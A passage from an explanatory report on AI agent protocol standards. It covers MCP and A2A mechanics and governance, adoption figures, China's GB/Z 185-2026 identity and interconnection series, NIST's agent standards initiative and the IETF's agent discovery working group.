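| Who helped to write it | Telephone administrations across Europe, with rival manufacturers lobbying them | Computer makers, telephone companies and experts from many countries | The NSA, in secret |
| Did it work in products? | Yes, from about 1992 | Partly, and late | Calls were secure, but users could avoid the government's access |
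| Outcome | 69% of the world's digital subscribers in 2000 | US requirement ended in 1995 | Abandoned by the end of the 1990s |

Wide participation does not explain why GSM succeeded and OSI failed, because OSI probably had more of it. The GSM committee quarrelled too, but its operators were going to buy what it designed, and from 1987 they had a launch date. OSI's committees could postpone a disagreement by adding another option to the standard. A lack of participation may still hurt a standard, since Clipper's designers shared the work with nobody and found few allies.

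The clearest difference is timing. In 1987 Europe's existing networks were small and incompatible with one another, and CDMA was years away from the market. But TCP/IP had been running for more than seven years when GOSIP took effect, and Clipper had to compete with encryption that people could already buy. WAPI and TD-SCDMA also arrived after strong rivals had products or were close to having them.

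Governments also controlled spectrum, which every GSM operator legally needed, whereas anybody could install TCP/IP. Such control is not enough by itself. The US government controlled export licences, which mattered a great deal to manufacturers, but it could not create demand for Clipper. China's control of spectrum did not win TD-SCDMA many operators abroad. Agent protocols are software, so governments have nothing quite like spectrum to withhold, although a compulsory register of agents would come closer.

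Three cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because GSM had all of them. It is unclear whether its spectrum and committed buyers would have been enough against an established digital rival. The cases are also famous, and many other government standards may have succeeded or failed and been forgotten. The statistical comparison of mobile markets covers more countries, but it measures the effect of having a single standard, whoever chose it. According to the study, countries that adopt a technology early may also differ from the rest in ways that bias such estimates.

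The evidence that timing matters is somewhat better than the evidence for the other conditions, because the theory of installed bases predicts it and the two Chinese campaigns fit the pattern. ARPA's success with TCP/IP in 1983 fits less well, since its contractors already had a working protocol and had to give it up. But ARPA owned the network and could switch off the old protocol, a power the governments behind OSI and Clipper lacked.

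## Which agent protocols are in use today, and who controls them?

A national agent protocol that arrives in 2026 has to compete with MCP and A2A, which developers already use. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) hosts both. Most of its leaders work for American companies, but Chinese companies use both protocols, and several have joined the foundation.

### How MCP works

MCP connects an application to a server. In the travel example, the application is the traveller's assistant, which contains a language model, and the server is a program that the airline runs in front of its booking system. The model chooses what to do, but only the application sends requests to the server.

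The application starts by asking the server for its tool list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the information the tool needs. The model may never have come across this airline before, so it relies on the descriptions to choose a tool. The application then sends a tool call. Without its technical details, a call to the airline's search tool looks like this:

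```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search",
            "arguments": {"from": "London",
                          "to": "Kuala Lumpur",
                          "date": "2027-03-12"}}}
```

The server runs the search and sends back a result:

```
{"resultType": "complete",
 "content": [{"type": "text",
              "text": "Departs 10:55, $610"}]}
```

The application passes this to the model, which can compare the fare with the $900 budget and call the "book" tool, leaving $290 for the hotel.

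### What changed in July 2026

Before July 2026, the application and the server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and a set of features. The server could also open a session and give it a number, which the application then had to include in every request. A busy airline runs many copies of its server and spreads requests among them. If the handshake went to one copy and the search to another, the second might not recognise the session, and the search would fail. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* shows the messages before and after the July 2026 change.

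The new version has no handshake and no sessions. Each request carries the details the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. If the airline has to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished booking, its server returns a reference, which the model includes in the next call.

A drawback is that an application that loses its connection in the middle of a reply can no longer resume it and has to send the request again as a new one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Repeating a search does no harm, but the airline now has to make sure that a repeated "book" request does not buy a second ticket.

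Servers can also now request a user's input without keeping a connection open while the user decides. If an airline wants a traveller to confirm a fare, for example, its server replies that it needs more input, and the application repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, expects to use this to get a user's approval before a query deletes data, according to the Model Context Protocol project's announcement.

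The tool's name now appears in a header, outside the message body. A company's network equipment could therefore allow "search" and block "book" without reading the body.

Developers have to rewrite servers that depended on sessions. In return, the project promised to keep any feature for at least twelve months after deciding to remove it. That makes MCP somewhat easier to build on, though a year is much less time than most formal standards last.

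### How A2A works

A2A's main assumption is that an agent cannot see inside the agent it is dealing with. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, an assistant dealing with a hotel agent gets an agent card, an identifier for the task and reports on the task's state, but not the hotel agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

The card lists the agent's skills, the versions of A2A it supports and the security checks it requires. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) calls the card a contract for starting an interaction. The hotel's agent can answer a simple question, such as whether there is a pool, with a single message. For longer work it opens a task, which can pause when the agent needs information or authorisation. The task's output, such as a booking confirmation, is called an artifact.

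Here is how the hotel booking might go, using two of the operations in version 1.0:

| Operation | What the assistant sends | What the hotel's agent returns |
|---|---|---|
| SendMessage | A request for three nights from 13 March, for at most $290 | A new task, numbered 4471, in the state "working" |
| GetTask | The task number | The state "input required", with a question about twin beds |
| SendMessage | The task number and the answer | The state "working" |
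| GetTask | The task number | The state "completed", with a confirmation for $285 as the artifact |

The hotel's agent does not show the assistant how it found the room. This protects the hotel's business secrets and lets the hotel change its software freely, but the assistant can evaluate the agent only by its card and its results.

A2A has no single register of agents. Jones and Blount explain that an organisation can use a public catalogue, keep an internal one or give its software the addresses of the agent cards it needs.

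### Why the two mostly fit together

The hotel's agent can receive the booking over A2A and use MCP to check which rooms are free. In a similar example from Jones and Blount, a restaurant manager's agent reads the kitchen's inventory over MCP and orders ingredients from suppliers' agents over A2A. If an ingredient has run out, a supplier's agent can suggest a substitute, which a simple tool would not do.

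But the boundary between MCP and A2A is not sharp. Jones and Blount accept that a developer could offer a simple A2A skill as an MCP tool instead. MCP also has an official extension for long-running work, in which the server returns a reference and the application checks on progress, much as in A2A. Communication between agents was one of MCP's four priorities from March to August, according to the list of posts that includes *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). A hotel that already runs an MCP server might decide that it does not need A2A. Having both protocols in one foundation makes such overlaps easier to settle, but it does not oblige either project to avoid adding functions that the other already provides.

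Other protocols either work with these two or are much smaller. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol is now part of A2A. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project also covered in the survey by Yang and colleagues, uses decentralised identifiers, which let agents prove who they are without a central registrar. For shopping, the Universal Commerce Protocol structures a checkout and works with the Agent Payments Protocol from the travel example. More than 60 organisations in payments and finance supported the Agent Payments Protocol by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026).

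An A2A agent can declare either shopping protocol on its card as an extension. It can also make an extension compulsory. An assistant that follows A2A but does not support a compulsory extension cannot do business with that agent.

### Who can change them

MCP belonged to Anthropic until December 2025, when it became one of the founding projects of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). A2A moved to the AAIF in August 2026 from another part of the Linux Foundation, to which Google had previously given it. By late October the AAIF was hosting ten projects, according to its *Projects*.

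The foundation's board does not write the specifications. Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. The project's governance rules give its two lead maintainers a veto over any decision. The lead maintainers also appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, so in practice the veto cannot be removed unless one of them proposes it. Any change to the rules also needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects.

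The lead maintainers of MCP, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic. Soria Parra helped invent the protocol, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April. The other core maintainers include employees of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and OpenAI. Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP, but two of its employees can still block any change to it.

A2A had a broader base of companies from when it joined the Linux Foundation. Its founding organisations there included Google, AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, all American except SAP, which is German.

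In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's Governing Board had eight members, from AWS, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic, Bloomberg and Shopify. Shopify is Canadian, and the other seven companies are American. AWS's David Nalley is the chair. The Shopify executive is the only representative of the Gold members, the second tier. That tier has dozens of firms, including three of China's largest technology companies, Huawei, Lenovo and Ant Group.

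A separate technical committee reviews projects that want to join. Each member in the top tier, Platinum, has one seat, according to Nalley (2026) in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. The Agentic AI Foundation lists eight companies on the committee, all American, with Anthropic as chair and Microsoft as co-chair.

### Does the foundation entrench American firms?

Critics could argue that the foundation protects American companies' lead by presenting their technology as neutral. China's industry ministry made a milder version of this criticism when it complained about the lack of an international consensus.

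The Agentic AI Foundation replies that neutral governance protects everyone who builds on the protocols. It argues that the direct competitors among A2A's partners would not stay together if any one of them were in control. The MCP project assigns maintainer positions to individuals instead of employers, partly to prevent any single organisation from taking control, according to its governance proposal.

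This addresses the fear that Google will change A2A to suit its own products well enough, but it is less reassuring to a Chinese company such as Huawei, which rivalry between Google and Microsoft does not help if both want the same thing. A Chinese company worries more about American firms as a group than about any one of them, and also about the American law that the Linux Foundation has to follow.

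Contributors to MCP publish their work under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy the specification, change it and use it commercially. If the foundation shut out a Chinese company, the company could keep using the version it had or write its own. But the licence does not give the company a vote on the next version, and a separate Chinese version would gradually become incompatible with the one its partners abroad use. American firms' advantage comes mostly from deciding what goes into future versions, and it grows as more people adopt the protocols.

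### What the adoption figures count

The figures that supporters quote measure quite different things.

| Figure | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 305 members | Agentic AI Foundation, October 2026 | Organisations that have joined the foundation, whether or not they use its protocols |
| Over 150 organisations | Linux Foundation, April 2026 | Organisations that support A2A |
| Close to 500 million downloads a month | Model Context Protocol, July 2026 | Copies of the main MCP software kits, including those that automatic systems fetch |
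| Over 950 servers | Anthropic, July 2026 | MCP servers in the directory for Anthropic's assistant, Claude |

The foundation's membership has grown quickly. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that it started with fewer than 40 members in December 2025. It had 146 in February, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and 190 in May. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced on 22 October that it had reached 305. Eighteen of the newest members are associates, a group that includes universities, non-profits and NIST, the American standards agency. They may have joined to follow or influence the work, so their membership is poor evidence of adoption.

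The figure for A2A has moved less. Over 150 organisations supported it in April 2026, three times as many as a year earlier, but the foundation was still quoting "over 150" in August. Either growth had slowed or the count had not been updated. Developers' attention may have peaked too. The Agentic AI Foundation's project page shows 6,198 GitHub stars for A2A, 70% fewer than the year before. This presumably counts only new stars, since the Linux Foundation reported more than 22,000 in total in April. A star is only a bookmark, and new projects tend to collect most of theirs early, so the fall does not mean that people have stopped using A2A. The same page lists 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations, which is better evidence of commitment because contributing takes work.

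Cloud support is better evidence of A2A's adoption than membership is. Google, Microsoft and AWS compete for the same customers, yet all three have built A2A into the platforms on which their customers run agents. A developer on any of them can now offer an A2A agent with little extra work. Cloud support shows only that developers can use A2A, but the Linux Foundation reports that companies in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations already do. It doesn't say how many tasks their agents exchange.

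The evidence of actual use is somewhat better for MCP. Anthropic says that millions of people use the servers in Claude's directory every day. Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers find faults in other software, reports strong adoption of MCP and says agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. That figure measures what agents did, but it comes from one company whose customers are mostly programmers. A comparable figure for hotels or airlines would be much better evidence of whether MCP has spread beyond software firms.

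### What Chinese companies do

Chinese companies adopted MCP early. Alipay, Ant Group's payment service, has offered an MCP server since 2025 that lets agents call its payment functions as tools. The state newspaper Guangming Daily reported in March 2026 that Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba had also adopted MCP, and that connecting agents across their platforms still required extra development (*智能体互联网：雏形已现，新题待解*).

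The newspaper describes a Beijing office worker whose agent drew up a stock list. When the worker tried to pass the list to a delivery agent, an error message appeared saying that the protocols did not match, and the worker had to export the data by hand. The worker needed A2A or a Chinese protocol such as AIP, which goes with the national series, because MCP alone would not have solved the problem. Li Xing, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that good technology is only the foundation for a standard, and that the key is whether people everywhere adopt it voluntarily.

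Ant Group joined the AAIF as a Gold member in October 2026. The foundation says Ant will contribute its experience with communication between agents and with tasks that users authorise across several systems. These areas overlap closely with the Chinese national series. Ant may want a say in both efforts, as Huawei does.

Huawei has gone further and helped adapt A2A for its own industry. Telecoms companies released a test version of A2A-T (Agent-to-Agent for Telecom) through the industry association TM Forum in February 2026. According to Verdict (2026), Huawei then announced it would publish the supporting software as open source at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Huawei says A2A-T cuts the time to connect two systems from months to days, but its announcement gives no test results. The planned software includes development tools, a program for coordinating agents' work, and a registry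 that authenticates agents, locates them and tracks their skills.

The registry matters most for the contest over protocols. A2A leaves each organisation to decide how its agents find one another, and Huawei has added a registry for telecoms operators while still using A2A. China's national series also gives agents a registry, but uses a separate protocol. Huawei's approach suggests that a government mainly wanting to register and identify agents could get much of that by adding to A2A instead of replacing it.

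## What is China's national agent standard, and how far has it spread?

GB/Z 185-2026 is a series of seven guidance documents on how AI agents in China should identify themselves, find one another, work together and use tools. Its companion protocol is AIP (Agent Interconnection Protocols). Under the series, an agent registers with a provider before it deals with other agents, which neither MCP nor A2A requires. By late July 2026, providers had issued just over 2,000 identity codes and more than 50 organisations were running pilots. There is no public evidence of how much work agents do over the protocol.

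### Seven parts and five domains

The standard has seven parts, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and Lu (2026), *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua that relies on the market regulator. Ma counted eight documents on 9 June, but the same article names only seven subjects. The titles below come from SESEC, and the last column applies them to a hotel's booking agent.

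| Part | Title | What it covers for the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | Who runs which services |
| 2 | Identity code | The number that identifies its agent |
| 3 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication |
| 4 | Agent description | What its agent can do |
| 5 | Agent discovery | How a traveller's assistant finds its agent |
| 6 | Agent interaction | How its agent exchanges messages with one agent or several |
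| 7 | Agent tool invocation | How its agent calls the room database |

Part 1 divides the work among five "domains", or areas of responsibility. The traveller is in the user domain, and the assistant and the hotel's agent are in the agent domain. The management service domain issues and checks identities and credentials. The interconnection service domain keeps descriptions of agents, matches them to requests and routes messages. The room database is in the resource access domain. Most of what is new about the Chinese series is in the management and interconnection services, because the assistant and the hotel would not need equivalents of them under A2A.

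*Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with nearly the same five domains in much more detail. Liu, Yu and colleagues, who work at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force in January. The two designs are so similar that they probably share an origin, though the national documents may differ in places.

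### One agent from registration to revocation

A hotel in Hangzhou that wanted its booking agent to work under the Chinese series would first apply to a registration provider for an identity code and credentials. The ministry describes the code as hierarchical. In the design by Liu and colleagues, a code can contain the registration centre, the company that provides the agent, serial numbers for the agent and for a particular copy of it, and a check code. In the invented code 07-5521-0003-12-8, 07 is the registration centre, 5521 is the company, 0003 is the company's third agent, 12 is the twelfth running copy of that agent, and 8 is the check code, which would help to catch typing errors.

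Anyone could copy that number, so the agent also needs a credential that is hard to forge, such as a certificate, to prove the number is its own. Under A2A, the hotel could sign its own card, and other agents would have to decide whether to trust the key. MCP has no equivalent of the identity code and leaves each server's operator to decide who may call its tools.

Another way to vouch for an agent is to use web domain names. According to Alibaba Cloud's guide *My agents*, the company's registration service requires the person registering to prove their identity and to control the agent's domain, then issues a certificate. That would suit the hotel, which has a website. It is awkward for an assistant on a traveller's phone, which usually has no domain of its own, whereas a code works for both.

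The hotel next registers a description of what its agent can do. In the university design, a service checks that the description is complete, decides whether to publish it and can remove it later. The description resembles an A2A agent card, which has fields for the agent's name, version, web addresses and features, according to Google Cloud's *JSON 架构*. Google also runs a registry where its customers can list A2A agents and MCP servers, and the registry checks each file against the published format. But the hotel can publish an A2A card without using any registry.

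When a traveller wants a room in Hangzhou, the assistant sends a request to a discovery service, which compares it with the registered descriptions and returns a list of candidates. With A2A, the assistant needs either the hotel's address or a catalogue that contains it. A discovery service is more convenient, but it also determines which hotels the traveller sees. Liu and colleagues recommend that it search among the agents in its own domain, with searching across domains optional. If the national series has the same rule, it could reproduce some of the isolation it is meant to end, because an assistant using one provider might not find a hotel registered with another unless the two providers had agreed to trust each other.

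The assistant and the hotel's agent must then authenticate each other. Each presents its credential, and a verification service can confirm that it is genuine and still valid. WAPI used a similar arrangement for laptops and access points. Liu and colleagues recommend TLS 1.3, which already protects much of the web, so unlike WAPI, this version doesn't need a special cipher. Under A2A, the hotel states on its card which checks it requires. It could choose equally strict checks or none.

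Agents can then talk in pairs or in groups. Suppose the traveller's flight is six hours late. If the assistant, the hotel's agent and a taxi firm's agent belonged to one group, the assistant could tell both companies with a single message. Under A2A it would message each one separately. The difference is small with three agents, but if fifty factory machines had to keep one another informed, each would send one message to a distribution service instead of 49 to the other machines.

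To confirm the room, the hotel's agent calls the room database. Part 7 covers the process and data formats for such calls, as MCP already does. The ministry says identity checks and permissions apply here too, so the database could refuse a call that the agent's credential does not allow.

Suppose the hotel's agent starts confirming rooms that don't exist. The registration provider can suspend its identity, and the next assistant that checks the credential will see the suspension and refuse to book. The provider can reactivate the identity once the hotel has fixed the fault, or revoke it if the hotel closes. Nobody has this power under A2A, so each of the hotel's partners would have to discover the problem and stop dealing with the agent.

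Suspension has limits, however. An assistant that checked credentials only once a day could keep booking for up to 24 hours after a suspension. The suspended agent also keeps running on the hotel's computers and can still deal with partners that do not ask for a code.

| Step | GB/Z 185-2026 | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Code and credentials from a registration provider | No identity code for agents | Card on the agent's own web address, with an optional signature |
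| Description | Registered with a service | Tool list from the server | Agent card |
| Discovery | A service matches requests to descriptions | Outside directories, or an address the user supplies | A known address or a catalogue |
| Authentication | Both agents, before any exchange | The server's operator decides | The card states what the agent requires |
| Interaction | Pairs, groups or a mixture | An application calls a server | One agent gives another a task |
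| Tool calls | Part 7 | The protocol's main purpose | Left to each agent |
| Withdrawal | Provider suspends or revokes the identity | Each server can refuse callers | Each partner decides for itself |

### Why China did not simply adopt MCP and A2A

The ministry argues that agents from different vendors have no common rules for identity, description, discovery, collaboration or tool calls, which makes them expensive to connect and hard to manage. It adds that MCP and A2A do not fully meet industry's needs, but does not specify which needs are unmet.

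Zhu Meina, a deputy director in the national regulator's standards department, made a narrower claim. According to SESEC, Zhu's reasons for the series included weak traceability and identity management, and the lack of international consensus on how to manage agents' identities. That lack of consensus is hard to dispute, since neither A2A nor MCP settles who should vouch for an agent's identity.

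The ministry's broader claim is weaker, because MCP already handles tool calls, A2A already lets agents hand over tasks, and large Chinese companies use both. The lack of an identity system is a good reason to write Parts 2 and 3, and perhaps Part 5, but it does not explain why China needed its own rules for interaction and tool calls. Huawei's version of A2A for telecoms operators adds a registry and keeps the rest of the protocol.

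Officials also expect economic benefits, with companies reusing standard components, writing less custom software and bringing products to market sooner. In June 2026 Securities Times, a state-owned financial newspaper, reported a further argument from Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), the state institute that led the drafting. He said a common way to describe and find agents would let smaller firms join the main networks. That could help in China, where a few big platforms control most online services and have been slow to connect their agents. But a small hotel would gain little unless those platforms accepted requests from outside, and the standard is a guidance document that can't require them to.

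Control is probably the better explanation for the full set of seven parts. A country that adopts A2A accepts whatever its maintainers put in the next version, while the Chinese authorities can revise their own series when they like. The ministry says connections between agents should be trustworthy, controllable and traceable. These aims depend on registration, which also lets the state find out who is behind an agent.

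### How the series was made

Work on the series began well before the government's policy on agents. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CESI and more than 80 companies, universities and other bodies launched a joint initiative to build agent protocols. In December, 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University, China Telecom and Inspur's enterprise software arm, became the first to test the resulting protocol. Ma takes much of this history from Inspur, which was promoting its own role.

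By the press conference on 26 June 2026, the initiative had grown to more than 100 companies. The drafters had received over 600 public comments and built a prototype to check the main functions, according to Securities Times. Ma puts the number of drafting bodies at more than 30, while the ministry says more than 70 "key enterprises" took part. Securities Times also reports more than 70, but counts universities and research institutes among them, and says over a hundred experts were involved. The official figure of more than 70 is the better one, though not all of the participants were companies.

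On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, which summarises a Caixin analysis, reports that the policy calls for faster work on standards, including AIP, and that the government is exploring a registration platform for agents. The policy also divides decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. On the trip, for example, the traveller might choose the destination, authorise the assistant to spend up to $900, and let it pick between two similar rooms.

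The same summary reports that the government had blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a maker of general-purpose agents, about two weeks earlier. China Policy reads this as a sign that the government now regards agents as strategically sensitive. The policy also advances a target of more than 70% penetration for new smart devices and agents by 2027. That target concerns agents in general, so a company could help meet it without using AIP.

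The series took about eleven months from the launch of the initiative to publication, which is quick compared with the eighteen months or more that a standard usually takes at ISO. The trade publication Forkast describes a synchronised strategy that moved from domestic policy to a national standard and then to promotion abroad in 80 days. Its dates are right, but it exaggerates the speed. The policy endorsed work that was nearly finished, since the first pilots had started five months earlier and the government had approved the series by 9 June, about a month after the policy.

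The industry ministry has a separate 2026–2028 plan for AI in telecoms and computer networks. *Beijing Published the Blueprint for a National AI Agent Operating System*, Wilcox's commentary based on the Chinese text, reports that the plan calls for an agent communication protocol without mentioning MCP or A2A. Wilcox concludes that China is building a parallel system from scratch, and that by 2028–2030 agents inside the country will be unable to work with those outside it.

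That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Wilcox relies heavily on reading the phrase 自主智能体通信协议 as a home-grown protocol, but it can equally mean a communication protocol for autonomous agents. Chinese agents may also keep using MCP even though the plan doesn't mention it. Wilcox doesn't discuss GB/Z 185 either, so it is unclear whether the plan refers to AIP or to something else.

AIP is not the only Chinese candidate. GMT8 Press reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has released a Trusted Handshake Protocol, which also deals with trust between agents, with Tencent, Huawei, ZTE, two state telecom operators and others. Huawei has worked on the national series, this protocol and A2A, presumably because it does not know which one its customers will want. Rival Chinese protocols would weaken the national series' claim to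 end fragmentation at home.

### Guidance now, a mandatory code later

Zhu said the regulator published the series as voluntary guidance because this can accommodate several technical approaches and leaves companies room to make mistakes. This suggests a company may be able to keep its MCP servers while it tries the Chinese rules for identity.

The identity system currently gives codes only to agents whose owners volunteer. The ambition is to cover all AI agents, which is how the state broadcaster CCTV described the system, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026).

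The regulator plans to make the identity code standards mandatory after the pilots but has not given a date. Securities Times quotes Zhu as saying only that this will happen at a suitable time, and the regulator does not appear to have published a draft since.

The plan covers only the identity codes in the series. If the authorities required only a code, the Hangzhou hotel could register its agent and keep taking bookings over A2A, much as phone makers added WAPI and kept Wi-Fi. Registration would then spread, but AIP would not. The rule would matter much more if it also required agents to refuse partners without a code, because a foreign traveller's assistant could then book the room only if somebody had registered the assistant in China.

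Further standards, for auditing agents and for transactions between them, are in preparation, and SESEC notes that nobody has said whether they will be mandatory. The May policy supports mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so agents in those sectors might face compulsory rules before others do.

### How far it has spread

Yicai's figure of just over 2,000 identity codes refers to the first batch, which officials handed out to agents in "key industries" at a ceremony in Beijing in July. If the 50 or so organisations in the pilots received all of them, each would have about 40, enough to test a system but far too few for ordinary commerce in a country of China's size. There may be fewer separate products than codes. If the national code counts running copies, as the university design allows, a company that runs twenty copies of one agent could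 hold twenty codes.

The organisations involved are more encouraging than the number of codes. Daily News' *China Launches First National Standard Pilot for AI Agent Interoperability*, a short automated digest, lists 18 participants at a pilot launch in Beijing, including the meal delivery and local services company Meituan, the ride-hailing company Didi, and Lenovo. A traveller's assistant that could order a taxi from Didi and dinner from Meituan through one protocol would be useful to ordinary people, but the digest does not say whether customers can do this yet. It is also unclear how the 18 relate to the 27 organisations from December or the 50 that officials counted in June.

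The same digest reports the release of AIP 2.1 as open-source software on AtomGit, a Chinese code-sharing site. It describes the protocol as decentralised, which is possible in a system built on registration because a provider may issue agents' identities while the agents message each other directly. According to the digest, AIP 2.1 also handles payment between agents, so the software may be ahead of the national standards, which do not yet cover transactions.

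Foreign developers can try the open-source release of AIP without asking anyone in China, but they are more likely to look on GitHub, where the rival handshake protocol is also available. An agent built with the software would probably still need an identity code from a provider before registered agents would deal with it.

Promotion abroad has only just begun. The organisers presented an English translation of the series at the 2026 World AI Conference in July. Yicai reports plans for Russian and Arabic versions and for promotion across the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The English translation allows a foreign business, such as a hotel in Kuala Lumpur, to find out what connecting to a Chinese assistant would involve, but there are no reports of a company outside China adopting the protocol.

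As of early December 2026, there appear to be no later public figures for identity codes, no pilot results and no measure of traffic over AIP. Pilots often take longer than four months to produce results, and companies may not want to publish them. Still, Chinese state media gave the first 2,000 codes a good deal of attention and would probably have reported a jump to 200,000. The lack of such a report is weak evidence that the series has spread slowly since July.

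## What are the United States and the international standards bodies doing?

The United States government is supporting the agent protocols that companies and open-source projects are already developing, rather than writing its own. Its standards agency, NIST, began a programme to do this in February 2026. Among the international bodies, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which wrote many of the internet's basic protocols, has been especially active. In October it approved a working group on how software finds agents. Chinese and Western engineers also jointly sponsored a larger proposal, but most of the engineers who voted on its scope in July thought the scope was wrong.

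### NIST's initiative

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, runs the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars. The first is to help industry develop agent standards and to promote American leadership in international standards bodies. The second is to support community-maintained open-source protocols. The third is research on agent security and identity. NIST worries that adoption will be slow if people cannot trust agents or connect them to one another. It also wants to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

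Under the first pillar, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the agency holds technical meetings and looks for gaps that voluntary guidelines could fill. An obvious gap is that A2A lets hotels publish unsigned agent cards. NIST could recommend signing, but hotels could ignore the advice.

For the first few months, NIST mostly announced steps to gather information. It asked for comments on the security of agents by 9 March and on a concept paper about their identity and authorisation by 2 April, and it planned to hold listening sessions from April. In May, GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reported that CAISI was working on barriers to adopting agents in healthcare, finance and education. In October NIST joined the AAIF as an associate member. Associate membership is a good way to learn what the maintainers are planning, but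 it does not appear to give NIST a say over the specifications.

### Backing a protocol instead of writing one

The Chinese authorities control GB/Z 185-2026, while American officials who disliked a change to MCP would have to persuade its maintainers. In return, the United States does not have to pay anyone to adopt a protocol, guess which version will last, or get existing users to switch, since they already use American protocols.

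This approach suits a country whose companies are ahead. It would do much less for a government whose companies arrived late, which is roughly China's position. It is also less neutral than it looks. A Chinese firm deciding whether to trust the AAIF may notice that its members include an American agency with a stated aim of American dominance.

Some analysts in Washington want the government to treat agent standards more openly as a contest. *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), by two researchers at FDD, a national security think tank, argues that Chinese firms are releasing agents quickly to win customers around the world, and that Chinese participants often dominate international technical bodies. The researchers want NIST to write a framework that sorts agents by risk and makes their actions transparent and traceable to whoever is responsible.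 They say this would let the United States "compete with China on its own terms".

Network effects give this argument some support, since early influence over a standard is worth more than late influence. But most of the evidence concerns products. The researchers cite new models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI, and note that Alibaba designed its latest products to work with Western agents, which suggests that at least one large Chinese firm wants compatibility. They also cite Meta's purchase of the Chinese agent maker Manus, though Beijing has since shown that it will block such deals. The claim about dominance is hard to reconcile with WAPI's defeat in an ISO ballot, or with Sheehan and Feldgoise's doubts that China has gained much by manipulating committees. The framework seems equally useful whether or not China has agents.

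The European Union has put most of its effort into law. Its AI Act of 2024 separates legal requirements from technical standards, as European law usually does, and sets stricter requirements for riskier systems. The Act does not prescribe a message format for agents, so a hotel in Lisbon could use MCP, A2A or AIP. European companies try to influence the protocols directly. SAP helped found the A2A project at the Linux Foundation, and Nokia and Deutsche Telekom have worked on proposals at the IETF. The European standards bodies monitor the Chinese series through SESEC.

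### How the IETF decides

Anyone can take part in the IETF, in person or online. Participants state their employer when they speak, but they take part as individuals and do not represent a company or a country. The chairs of a group judge whether it has reached "rough consensus" on a technical question, which the IETF avoids deciding by majority vote. Rough consensus means that the group has dealt with the serious objections, even if some people still disagree.

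New work at the IETF often starts with a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. If the topic has enough support, its backers draft a charter that defines what a working group would and would not do. The IETF's steering group, made up of directors for different technical areas, must then approve the charter.

The IETF took up AI agents quickly. Its *Agentic AI communications* (2026) reports that an informal meeting at the IETF's 124th conference, in Montreal, drew 125 people in person and about as many online. By the Shenzhen conference in March 2026, there were so many proposals that the organisers held a session just to coordinate them. That session also covered work at the Linux Foundation and other bodies, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026).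 Three proposals then had their own sessions in Vienna in July.

### DAWN: finding an agent

DAWN deals with discovery, finding out that an agent exists and how to reach it. An engineer from Huawei's Canadian arm introduced the problem in Vienna, and one from China Mobile presented the uses. Much of the discussion was about scope. Eric Rescorla thought it was not plausible to search the whole internet for, say, an agent that translates French. He thought the easy part of the problem looked like something the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, could already do. Others wanted the group to cover trust as well, since some of the agents it helped people find would be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the responsible director, insisted on a narrow scope and hoped to have the group ready for the November conference.

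The charter then went to the steering group, and on 31 August one director, Roman Danyliw, blocked it. According to the IETF's published ballot record, Danyliw asked how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery across the internet. Danyliw also asked whether the working group could ignore security, since the draft required it only to "consider" protecting the information that agents exchange. No director had voted against the charter outright, but it could not pass until the objection was resolved.

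The approved charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), dates from October and differs on both points. The group must now protect all discovery information from tampering. It will work on three settings: a local network such as a shop's, a single organisation, and parties that already trust each other and connect over the internet.

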